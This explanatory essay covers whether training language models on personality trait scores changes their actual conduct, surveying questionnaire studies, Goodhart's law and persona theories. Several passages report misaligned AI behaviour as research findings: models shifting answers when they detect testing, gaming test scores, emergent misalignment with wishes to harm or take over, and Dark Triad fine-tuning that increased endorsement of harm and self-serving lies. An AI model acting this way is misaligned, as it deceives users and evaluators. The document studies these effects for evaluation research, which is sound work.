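# When training a language model to score higher on a trait also changes how it behaves

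## What a trait score measures and what training can change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts until the program continues text well. People now turn to such models for emotional support and ethical advice, and children talk to them (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*). Developers and researchers therefore want to know whether a given model tends to tell the truth, give way to a user who is wrong, or treat people kindly. Many of them have borrowed a method from personality psychology. They give the model a test and compute a trait score, the number that the test assigns to the model for a trait such as agreeableness or honesty. Psychologists have used such scores to predict how people behave, and researchers hoped the scores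 would also predict how models behave.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to score higher on a trait. The effect on its behaviour outside the test is much less clear. A model with a higher honesty score may deceive customers less often, or it may only answer questions about honesty differently.

### Three kinds of instrument

The oldest kind of instrument, or means of measuring a trait, is the questionnaire. Many studies of language models use the Big Five Inventory, a set of 44 short statements that psychologists wrote for people. It covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One agreeableness item reads "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature". The model replies with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and that number is its score on the item.

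For other items, agreement indicates a low level of the trait. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how manipulative chatbots change people's beliefs, lists "I am not really interested in others" among its agreeableness items. The scorer subtracts the reply to this item from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is the average over all the items for the trait, which would be 4 with just these two items and replies. A model that strongly agreed with both statements would score 5 and 1, an average of 3, so a habit of agreeing does not by itself produce a high score.

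Language models' questionnaire answers change easily, so researchers take precautions that a psychologist with human subjects would not need. Song and colleagues presented the answer scale both high to low and low to high and averaged the results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave every item to every model 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, because a model's replies can vary between runs.

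A second kind of test describes a situation and has the model choose a response. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test of 8,000 such questions. In one of them, somebody walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The model chooses between walking alone, keeping the walks social, taking up a new quiet hobby, and inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. Keeping the walks social and inviting the friend count as high extraversion, and the other two options count as low. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the four options. Two psychologists sorted options from a sample of 200 items into high and low, and their labels matched the intended ones 97.5% of the time.

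Finally, an instrument can be a judge, either a person or another language model, who rates what the model has written. Contreras used all three kinds on 25 models from 17 developers. The study had 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four options each. Each model also answered 20 everyday requests, including one for restaurant recommendations, five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

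Contreras compared the statements with the scenarios that targeted the same tendencies and found that they ranked the 25 models in unrelated ways. The average correlation was −0.07 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). A claim that training made a model "more agreeable" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which instrument produced the score.

### Disposition, conduct and predictive validity

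Most people who give a model a personality test care about its disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The term applies regardless of what in the model produces the tendency, and it does not imply feelings or an inner self. Lee and colleagues similarly treat personality as a lasting pattern in behaviour and language, not as an inner mechanism.

The important part of the definition is "across many situations". Song and colleagues reason that a model that scores as agreeable on the questionnaire should also favour agreeable replies when a user describes a conflict, such as whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. If it doesn't, the questionnaire may have measured something narrower. Dispositions also come in degrees. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description of a trait and counted how often eight models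 chose a high-trait option. For 51.9% of the agreeableness descriptions, the models did so in two or three of the five scenarios, a nearly even split. For 61.2% of the narcissism descriptions, they gave the same kind of answer in all five.

Conduct is what the model does in tasks that nobody presents as a test of the trait, such as answering a complaint, summarising a contract or advising on a quarrel. Predictive validity is how well a trait score predicts conduct. Researchers usually estimate it as the correlation, across models, between trait scores and how much of the trait the models show in their conduct.

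Contreras's results show how low predictive validity can be even before anyone trains on the test. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their answers was 0.09. For guardedness, a tendency to refuse and be cautious, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters placed it far above average. Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models even that is compatible with no correlation. The human ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates that the noise would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The study used only 20 requests, so a wider set might have shown more agreement.

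A test can miss in this way partly because a model can respond to test-like questions differently from other questions. Test-specific responding is the part of a trait score that comes from how the model handles such questions and not from its disposition. Transparent items, whose wording reveals which trait they measure, make this easy. For example, the word "forgiving" makes the trait easy to guess. Song and colleagues asked seven models to identify the trait or value behind each item and scored their answers from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.83 on the Big Five Inventory and 0.09 on realistic replies to users' questions, where the link to a trait is real but not stated. A model that can tell what an item measures can give the answer that its training has made seem desirable, even if it would behave differently elsewhere.

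### Four ways to change a model's behaviour

Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. Lee and colleagues, for instance, told models "You are an assistant with high extraversion" before testing them. The instruction works only while it remains in the conversation.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer collects examples of the desired responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. The adjusted weights then apply in every later conversation, whether or not the prompt asks for such responses.

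Each example in preference training holds two responses to the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, adjusts the weights to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In one family of models, Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a broad set of instructions raised the agreeableness score by 22.9 points on TRAIT's 100-point scale, and DPO then added 0.6. They attribute the small second change to the preference data, which contained about as many high-trait as low-trait responses. These results show changes in a trait score but do not measure conduct.

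In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks as the usual components of this stand-in. A trait instrument can also serve as the reward. In the simplest case, a judge rates each response for honesty.

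These methods may produce a persona, which is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "sycophantic" (inclined to flatter and agree). They may also produce transfer, where a trained trait appears in tasks or settings absent from the training data. For example, if a model learns candour from conversations about cooking and also becomes more candid about tax, the trait has transferred.

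### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. People usually quote Strathern's version, which Manheim (2020) gives in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law covers several failures. Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four of them in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. These failures often occur together but have different causes.

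Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score and the goal are not identical. Suppose that a score equals the quality of interest plus random error. Picking the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, so the quality is usually a little lower than the score suggests. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest player is seldom the best. Garrabrant considers this the most harmless of the four kinds of Goodhart effect.

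Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score moves outside the range in which people observed its link with the goal. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled at basketball despite his height. In reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation similarly pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the reward, where a high reward no longer indicates quality.

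In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims has a reason to manipulate the measure. A basketball scout who selects for height gives players a reason to lie about their height. Similarly, a company that knows which personality test its customers consult has a reason to train its model to score well on it.

The failure most relevant to trait training is causal Goodhart, in which a score is correlated with a goal but raising the score does not advance the goal. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask more questions in class also learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions. Students then ask more questions, but they ask the extra ones to earn marks, and some of these waste class time. The original correlation was real, presumably because interest in the subject led students both to ask questions and to learn. Grading the questions increased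 their number without increasing that interest.

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is that it disappears when one only selects among existing cases. If the teacher had picked out the students who already asked many questions, they would still have been better learners on average. The problem arose when the teacher got students to ask more questions. Likewise, when a developer chooses the most honest-seeming of ten finished models, that is selection, and the correlation between score and conduct, whatever its strength, still applies. Training one model until its score rises is an intervention, so that correlation is no longer guaranteed to hold. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, but training on trait scores looks like a reasonable candidate.

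Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can act. Acting on a shared cause of the score and the goal can move both. Acting on an intermediate step between the goal and the score can raise the score without changing the goal. An intervention can also change the score directly, as when a teacher alters the marks in the register. Whether training a model to score higher on a trait also changes its behavior depends on which of these the training resembles.

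### What causes what

A model's disposition affects both its answers on the test and its conduct elsewhere, while test-specific responding affects only its answers on the test. The score results from the disposition and test-specific responding, but it doesn't cause the disposition or the conduct. Score and conduct can therefore rise and fall together without either causing the other, because the disposition affects both, much as interest affected both questions and learning.

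*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments with 11 models that shared features of a model produce both its descriptions of itself and its behaviour, and that the two are correlated but neither causes the other. However, when a questionnaire stays in the same conversation as the later task, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and can influence what it does next. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and −0.07 across separate ones. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The explanation based on shared features alone therefore holds only when the questionnaire and the task take place in separate conversations, as they normally would in use.

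Training changes a model's trait score only indirectly, by changing the weights that produce both its test answers and its behavior. A change in the weights can strengthen the underlying disposition, so that the model answers and acts differently. It can also change only how the model handles test-like questions, or do some of each, and the score doesn't show how much of each occurred. Research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond when they know what a scoring rule looks for, calls a change in the quality the score should indicate "improvement" and a change in the score alone "gaming."

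Studies differ on whether a model's behavior changes along with its trait scores. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning aimed at narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness shifted models' questionnaire scores together with their answers to moral dilemmas and their lying. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Scores for kindly values on a questionnaire rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the probability of choosing replies that express the same values, in answer to real users' questions, rose in seven and fell in five. Instruction tuning changed which replies the models favored in broadly similar ways across models, but these changes did not match those on the questionnaire. The models chose from a fixed list of replies, so the result may not hold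 for replies they write freely.

### Splitting a gain in the score

Two short equations make the argument easier to follow. Let S be the trait score, D the strength of the disposition, R the contribution of test-specific responding, and C the conduct, with all four on the same scale:

S = D + R

C = D

When training changes a model, its score changes by the change in D plus the change in R, while its conduct changes only by the change in D. If we measure both before and after training, subtracting the change in conduct from the change in score gives the change in R, which is the test-specific part of the gain.

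Suppose a model scores 2.4 for honesty on a five-point scale, while raters who read its ordinary work give it 2.0. Test-specific responding then accounts for 0.4 points of the score. After training, the model scores 4.4 and the raters give it 2.5. Its disposition has improved by 0.5 points, and the other 1.5 points of the gain are test-specific. Someone who used the model only for work would see only a quarter of the gain. A higher score can reflect both improvement and gaming, as it does here.

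Conduct may also improve while the score stays flat, if training strengthens the disposition but weakens the model's habit of giving test answers that make it look good. A developer who watched only the score would miss the improvement.

These equations are a simplification. Conduct depends on the situation as well as the disposition. A model may be candid about its own mistakes but evasive about politics, and no single value of D can represent both. Conduct is also rarely measured on the same scale as the score. If researchers count lies or refusals, they must decide how many correspond to one point on a questionnaire.

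Conduct is also hard to measure. Language models often do the rating, and Contreras found that on responsiveness, a broad trait close to helpfulness, models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with the ratings of people who read a sample of the same responses. The samples are small, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. If the pattern is real, an AI judge may share some of the bias that inflates the test scores. In the worked example, human readers gave the trained model 2.5 for conduct. If an AI judge gave it 3.0 instead, the estimated improvement in the disposition would double, and the test-specific part would shrink from 1.5 points to 1.

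Keeping some questions secret, the usual defence against training on the test, has a related weakness. *Pander Score* (2026), which introduces an index of sycophancy, warns that developers could optimise the index directly and obtain models that pass without really improving. Its remedies include refreshing the public test propositions and keeping another set unpublished. The unpublished set would expose a model that had learned only the published propositions. It would be less effective against a model that had learned how to respond to that style of question in general, because the secret questions share the style. Separating D from that broader form of R requires measuring conduct in tasks that do not resemble the test.

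The subtraction above shows whether one model's conduct followed its score during training. It doesn't show whether the score still predicts how models differ in conduct after training. Suppose ten developers train ten models on the same honesty test. If every model becomes more honest but some also pick up far more test-specific responding than others, the ranking by score mostly reflects which models learned the test best, even though conduct improved in all of them. If instead every model gains exactly 2 points of test-specific responding and no honesty, the ranking is as informative as it was before, even though no model's conduct followed its score.

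Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point with the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, which contributes to success on both tests, the results will probably be less correlated afterwards. That does not make the students worse off. A developer who wants a more honest model cares mainly about how its conduct changes, while a buyer who compares ten models by their published scores needs those scores to still correlate with conduct.

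## The view that training teaches the model to answer the test

On the most sceptical view, a higher trait score after training mainly shows that the model now gives better answers about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "current alignment techniques shape outputs rather than dispositions", referring to instruction tuning and preference training.

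On this view, training has favoured replies that sound kind, patient and honest. The model treats a questionnaire item about having a forgiving nature like any other message, and it agrees because agreeing resembles those replies. Its advice to a user who wants revenge on a former friend may depend on other learned patterns, which training may not have changed. Training would then have made the model more likely to give the favoured answers on the test, but left its disposition roughly where it was.

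If this account is right, models should be able to tell which trait an item measures, and their scores should depend on that ability. Training should also raise their scores on items they recognise without changing their ordinary replies to match.

### Recognising the trait

*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with language models that included GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2. When the models had seen enough personality questions to infer that they were being tested, their answers moved towards the desirable ends of the scales. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, and people do it too.

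Song and colleagues, who revised their study in September 2026, measured how easily models can identify what an item is about. They used eight open models, whose weights anyone can download: a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. Besides the Big Five Inventory, they used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people who each hold one of ten basic values and asks how similar the respondent is to each one. One description for "power" is of someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things.

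They paired every item with the definition of each trait or value and asked the model whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the items that belong to a trait and wrongly includes few others. Average F1 was 0.83 on the full Big Five Inventory, 0.80 on its ten-item version, 0.69 on the 40-item values questionnaire and 0.72 on its 21-item version, but only 0.09 on realistic replies. Larger models did better on the questionnaires but no better on the replies. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 0.98 on the full Big Five Inventory and 0.05 on the replies.

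The comparison is slightly unfair, because the prompts asked whether questionnaire items "measure" the trait but whether replies "primarily" measure it. Song and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on these prompts. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It matched 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11% to 26% of the replies.

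A model that recognises the trait doesn't necessarily change its answer to match it. A person can know what "forgiving" measures and still answer truthfully.

### Questionnaire answers against replies to users

A better test is whether a model's answers about itself match what it tends to write. Song and colleagues took 104 real messages from collections of chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how close such replies were to their own thinking. The researchers tagged a reply as agreeable if people who scored higher on agreeableness tended to identify with it more (a correlation of at least 0.30).

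The models saw only the user's message, with no list of options. For each reply, Song and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write exactly that text. They averaged the log probabilities over all replies with the same tag to rank the traits and values for each model, and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires. If benevolence ranks first and power last on the questionnaire, benevolent replies should be relatively probable and power-seeking ones relatively improbable.

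The table shows the correlation between pairs of rankings, averaged across the eight models. Longer replies are less probable regardless of content, so the last column repeats the analysis with the average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

| Comparison | Whole reply | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item with 21-item values questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 44-item with 10-item Big Five questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.77 |
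| Replies with 40-item values questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies with 21-item values questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Replies with 44-item Big Five questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies with 10-item Big Five questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Two questionnaires about the same traits agree well, so unstable answers can't explain why the questionnaires agree poorly with the replies. On the long Big Five Inventory, the correlation with the replies ranged from −0.50 for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B to 0.90 for Qwen 3 235B. Correlations based on a ranking of five traits can easily be extreme, but across all eight models, the questionnaires agreed with each other more than with the replies, and the gap was too large to be due to chance.

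The mismatch also varied too much between models for a researcher to correct for it. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the long values questionnaire, but most other values and traits ranked higher in some models and lower in others.

Earlier researchers had reason to trust the questionnaires because models give similar answers to different items about the same trait. In Song and colleagues' data, the trait an item belonged to explained about half of the variation in answers (53% for the long values questionnaire and 49% for the long Big Five Inventory), while random grouping would explain 23% and 9%. For replies to users' problems, trait explained no more of the variation than random grouping would. A model that rated itself consistently agreeable across nine statements didn't consistently favour agreeable replies from one problem to another.

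They found a similar split when they told the models to be a certain kind of person, such as someone elderly or right-wing. They compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine averaged 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies.

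These results support the sceptical view only if the probabilities of fixed replies are a good measure of how a model behaves, and they may not be. The probability of an exact text depends on its style and length as well as the attitude it expresses. Song and colleagues compared the five replies for each message with ten that the model wrote itself. The most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15, which is reassuring. For both Gemma 3 models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B, however, it typically ranked between ninth and eleventh, so those models would seldom write anything like these replies.

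The tags are also noisy. About 46 people rated each reply, and with so few raters a correlation of 0.30 turns up by chance roughly once in 50 times. Across the 5,200 combinations of reply and value, chance alone could account for about 100 of the 286 value tags.

Song and colleagues did check that, in people, the replies measure something related to the questionnaires. They used part of the sample to assign tags and tested the tags on everyone else. People's questionnaire scores weakly predicted which replies they identified with, with partial correlations of 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits. Whole profiles would probably agree better, because single ratings are noisy. Most participants rated only eight messages, which is too few to estimate how much better, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 0.3.

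The human ratings showed some of the grouping by value that was missing from the models' probabilities, but no significant grouping by Big Five trait. The lack of structure in the models' replies is therefore more informative about values than about traits such as agreeableness.

### Hiding the trait

The sceptical account predicts that models will answer less consistently if the items no longer reveal what they measure. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". An item about forgiving people became a description of someone who attends a friend's birthday a month after the friend let them down badly. They kept the intended trait, answer scale and scoring direction the same.

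On the Big Five Inventory, recognition fell from an F1 of 0.85 to 0.68. The share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a decline in all eight models. The values questionnaire changed less. Recognition fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The share explained fell from 53% to 43%, with a decline in five of the eight models, and this drop could be chance (p = 0.078). The rewriting hid the values less well than the traits, so the effect should be smaller if the sceptical account is right.

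The rewriting seems to have done more than add noise, because the questionnaires agreed more with the models' replies afterwards. The average rank correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for the Big Five. Concrete items are also narrower, so answers to them might be less consistent whoever gives them. Plenty of forgiving people skip birthday parties, for example. But if the rewriting had only added noise, the agreement should have fallen.

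So part of the mismatch between questionnaires and replies comes from wording that reveals the trait. Much of the mismatch remains after the rewriting, since 0.46 is still well below the 0.77 between two ordinary Big Five questionnaires. Some of what remains may arise because a model can still detect that it is rating itself on a scale, and so responds in a way specific to tests. Some may come from weaknesses in the reply measure.

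Another remedy is to leave the trait visible but remove the advantage of the nicer answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses forced-choice questions whose options are matched for desirability, so a model gains nothing by picking whatever sounds best. This would probably make a score harder to inflate by accident, but it doesn't by itself show that the score predicts how the model behaves.

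### Before and after instruction tuning

The evidence so far concerns finished models. Song and colleagues looked more directly at what training does by comparing models before and after instruction tuning. They tested the base (untuned) and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B. Because base models can't reliably answer a questionnaire in words, the researchers numbered the options and measured the probability that each model gave to each number.

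The study covered three socially desirable qualities: benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 0.88 points on average, on scales of five or six points, but the changes varied widely. In Gemma 3 4B, benevolence and universalism each rose by more than two points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one score rose by only 0.003 points and universalism fell slightly.

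The probability of a matching reply rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of 0.00. Taken at face value, this means the whole gain in questionnaire scores was specific to the test.

The two averages aren't directly comparable, however. The questionnaire figure is a change in raw points, which would also rise if tuning made a model agree more with everything. The reply figure is standardised, so it measures only how a quality changed relative to others. Song and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by standardising both profiles of ten values before subtracting the base model's from the tuned model's. Within each pair, the changes on the questionnaire and in the replies were still unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.10 and a range from −0.30 to 0.14.

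Noise in the reply measure can't be the whole explanation, because the changes in the replies were similar across the four pairs, with an average cosine of 0.78. These changes could reflect a change in values, or a change in preferred style or length that happens to favour some of the tagged replies. The study can't separate the two.

The most direct evidence for the sceptical view comes from giving the original and rewritten questionnaires to the untuned and tuned versions of each model. On the original values items, tuning raised the share of variation that the target value explained from 42% to 61%, with an increase in all four pairs. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at 45%. Tuning therefore made the models answer more systematically only where the value was easy to recognise. This pattern held in all four pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.0625, the smallest that four pairs can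 produce. It did not appear on the Big Five Inventory, where the effect went in the predicted direction in only two of the four pairs.

Han and colleagues compared six base models with their tuned versions and found a similar change in scores. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less between runs on every trait measured (the Big Five and self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals) except agreeableness. Part of this added stability may only reflect that tuned models are better at following instructions for filling in a form. Han and colleagues gave their behavioural tasks to tuned models only, so their data can't show whether behaviour changed along with the scores.

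### Whether tuned models act as they describe themselves

Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models both the questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from experiments on people. To measure risk-taking, they had each model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. To measure stereotyping, they had it pair names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". For sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer.

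The paper measures honesty in two ways. The model answers factual questions, half of which include invented names, and states how confident it is. It then reviews its answer and states its confidence again. The first measure is how well the initial confidence matches accuracy, and the second is how well the two confidence statements match each other. The paper has five tasks if the two honesty measures are counted separately.

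The predictions came from research on people, which finds, for example, that more agreeable people tend to conform more and people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%. Among individual models, only Qwen 3 235B was clearly above chance, matching the human direction in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

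The 2026 conference version of *The Personality Illusion* reaches the same conclusions. Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. haliseker tested two of them in an informal blog post, *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, and found that no self-reported trait predicted sycophancy in either. Two models are too few to settle the question, but the result gives no sign that longer deliberation closes the gap between self-report and behavior.

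At the usual threshold, chance alone would make about 5% of the links significant, so the 24% found suggests that the questionnaire answers carried some information about behaviour, although the repeated runs of each model may have exaggerated it. Checking whether the links run in the same direction as in humans tests whether models resemble people. A developer who only wants to predict a model's conduct needs a reliable link in either direction. If agreeable-sounding models were reliably *less* sycophantic, for example, the score would still predict sycophancy, even though it would fail as a copy of human personality. But the links in this study changed direction between tasks and between families of models, so they weren't reliable for prediction either.

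Han and colleagues ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and repetition, and estimated separately for each model whether higher trait scores went with more of the behaviour. This is a bit like asking whether a person who rates himself slightly kinder on Tuesday than on Monday also behaves more kindly on Tuesday. The answer may well be no for someone who is reliably kind. Han and colleagues also found that tuned models give especially stable answers, which leaves little variation in the scores to correlate with behaviour.

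Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, have since offered another reason for the weak links. Broad traits are poor predictors of particular actions even in people, where the correlations rarely exceed 0.20. The researchers repeated the comparison with 11 models and added questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in the card game. Big Five scores predicted behaviour as poorly as before. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three showed a significant correlation, no more than chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction. The specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as well as such questions do in people.

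That figure comes from runs where the questions and the task were in the same conversation. With separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen 3 235B, the only model that had passed the earlier test, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

For sycophancy, the models described themselves similarly in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). There may have been no stable tendency to conform in this task for a questionnaire to detect, whether or not the answers were sincere. For stereotyping, behaviour was almost perfectly stable, but models that expressed a stronger intention to judge without bias gave *more* stereotyped answers, even across separate conversations (−0.66). This is the best example in these studies of a desirable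 self-description that goes with worse behaviour.

### From these studies to training on a trait

There is strong evidence that a questionnaire score alone is a poor guide to how a model will treat users. The evidence that training raises scores without changing behavior is weaker, because we can infer little about the effects of changing a model's weights from correlations across finished models or across runs of one model.

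Only one comparison here, Song and colleagues' study of four pairs of models, measures both the score and something close to behaviour before and after training. Its results support the sceptical view, but the sample is tiny and the researchers scored replies that someone else had written. Song and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation, describing their measure as lying between a questionnaire and free writing. They limit their claims to the traits and values that this set of replies covers, and say the next step is to analyse freely written answers.

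Even those four pairs don't involve training on a trait. Instruction tuning aims to make a model helpful and able to follow requests, and the rise in benevolence was a by-product. Training a model on thousands of candid replies to ordinary questions is different, because the examples are themselves samples of the desired conduct. Rewarding the questionnaire score directly is different again, and would probably produce more test-specific responses than Song and colleagues saw. Han and colleagues tried to change a trait on purpose, but only with a prompt, which shifted the models' descriptions of themselves far more than their behaviour.

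Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. If that is right, it is a mistake to say that training has given a model an agreeable personality in the human sense. Training could still make the model give way to users more often, because a disposition requires much less than a personality does.

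Han and colleagues propose rewarding models for consistent behaviour in psychological tasks, such as staying honest under uncertainty or resisting pressure to conform. This proposal makes sense only if training can change a model's conduct when the reward depends on that conduct. It would also make the tasks less useful as tests, because part of their value was that developers had rarely trained on them.

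## The view that training changes a persona behind both answers and conduct

Other researchers think a language model learns whole characters, not just separate habits of reply. They would therefore expect a model that learns to answer like a certain kind of person to start acting like one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea most fully in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

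### A character as the shared cause

Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, teaches it to continue books, forum threads and other text. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a story well requires keeping track of the people in it. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible ending depends on David's ambition. They infer that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters. In later training, the model learns to write the assistant's lines in dialogues with a user. In their view, the assistant is one more character, and every training example is evidence about what sort of character it is.

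One questionnaire on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for gain, includes the item "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught". People who strongly agree with it probably cheat more than people who don't, and the text people write probably reflects this. Training a model to agree would then make its assistant character more of a cheat, in its questionnaire answers and everywhere else. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the training acts on a shared cause of the score and the conduct, so both change.

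The account makes sense of some otherwise odd results. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers now use the paper's title for any narrow training that produces broadly harmful behaviour. The broad harmfulness doesn't appear if the prompts in the same training data explicitly ask for insecure code. An obliging programmer would write the same code on request, so it no longer suggests malice.

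In a result closer to questionnaire training, which Marks and colleagues also cite, Berglund and colleagues (2023) changed a model's behavior by training it on statements about a character. The statements were many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

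The argument is weaker for good traits. Kind people rarely claim to be cruel, so an admission of cruelty is strong evidence about a character. But both kind people and people who want to look kind claim to be kind, so a model trained on such claims could learn to imitate either. Marks and colleagues reason similarly about a model whose developer wants to keep its instructions secret. They expect that training the model to claim it doesn't know the instructions, instead of saying it can't disclose them, would make the assistant a character more willing to lie. By the same logic, training a model to claim perfect honesty might produce a character who boasts about honesty.

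### Training on nothing but questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues tested this idea fairly directly by turning items from personality questionnaires into training data. They used the questionnaires for each of the Dark Triad traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism and which overlap in people. Each training example paired a statement, such as "It is wise to flatter important people", with the most extreme answer in the direction of the trait. The answer was always "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement" or the same sentence with "disagree". The researchers reworded some items so that the model agreed in half of the examples, which keeps it from simply learning to agree.

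The Machiavellianism set had 36 items, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items for its models. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned four GPT models from OpenAI, two Gemini models from Google and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each set and on all three combined. They also made four "light" variants of each model by reversing every answer, for a total of 56 variants.

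Each variant took the tests five times. The trait scores came from the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire that shares no items with the training sets. The closest thing to a test of conduct was a set of written scenarios. The model said whether it would endorse a harmful action in twenty dilemmas. In ten of them, neither moral principle nor the consequences justified the action, and in the other ten the harm produced a better overall outcome. The model also chose what to tell another player who knew less. In three rounds a lie earned the model more at the other player's expense, and in three others the truth helped the other player with little or no loss to the model.

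The table shows average results. The row for no training refers to the original models before fine-tuning.

| Training set | Endorsed unjustified harm | Endorsed harm for a greater good | Self-serving lies (of 3) | Helpful truths (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
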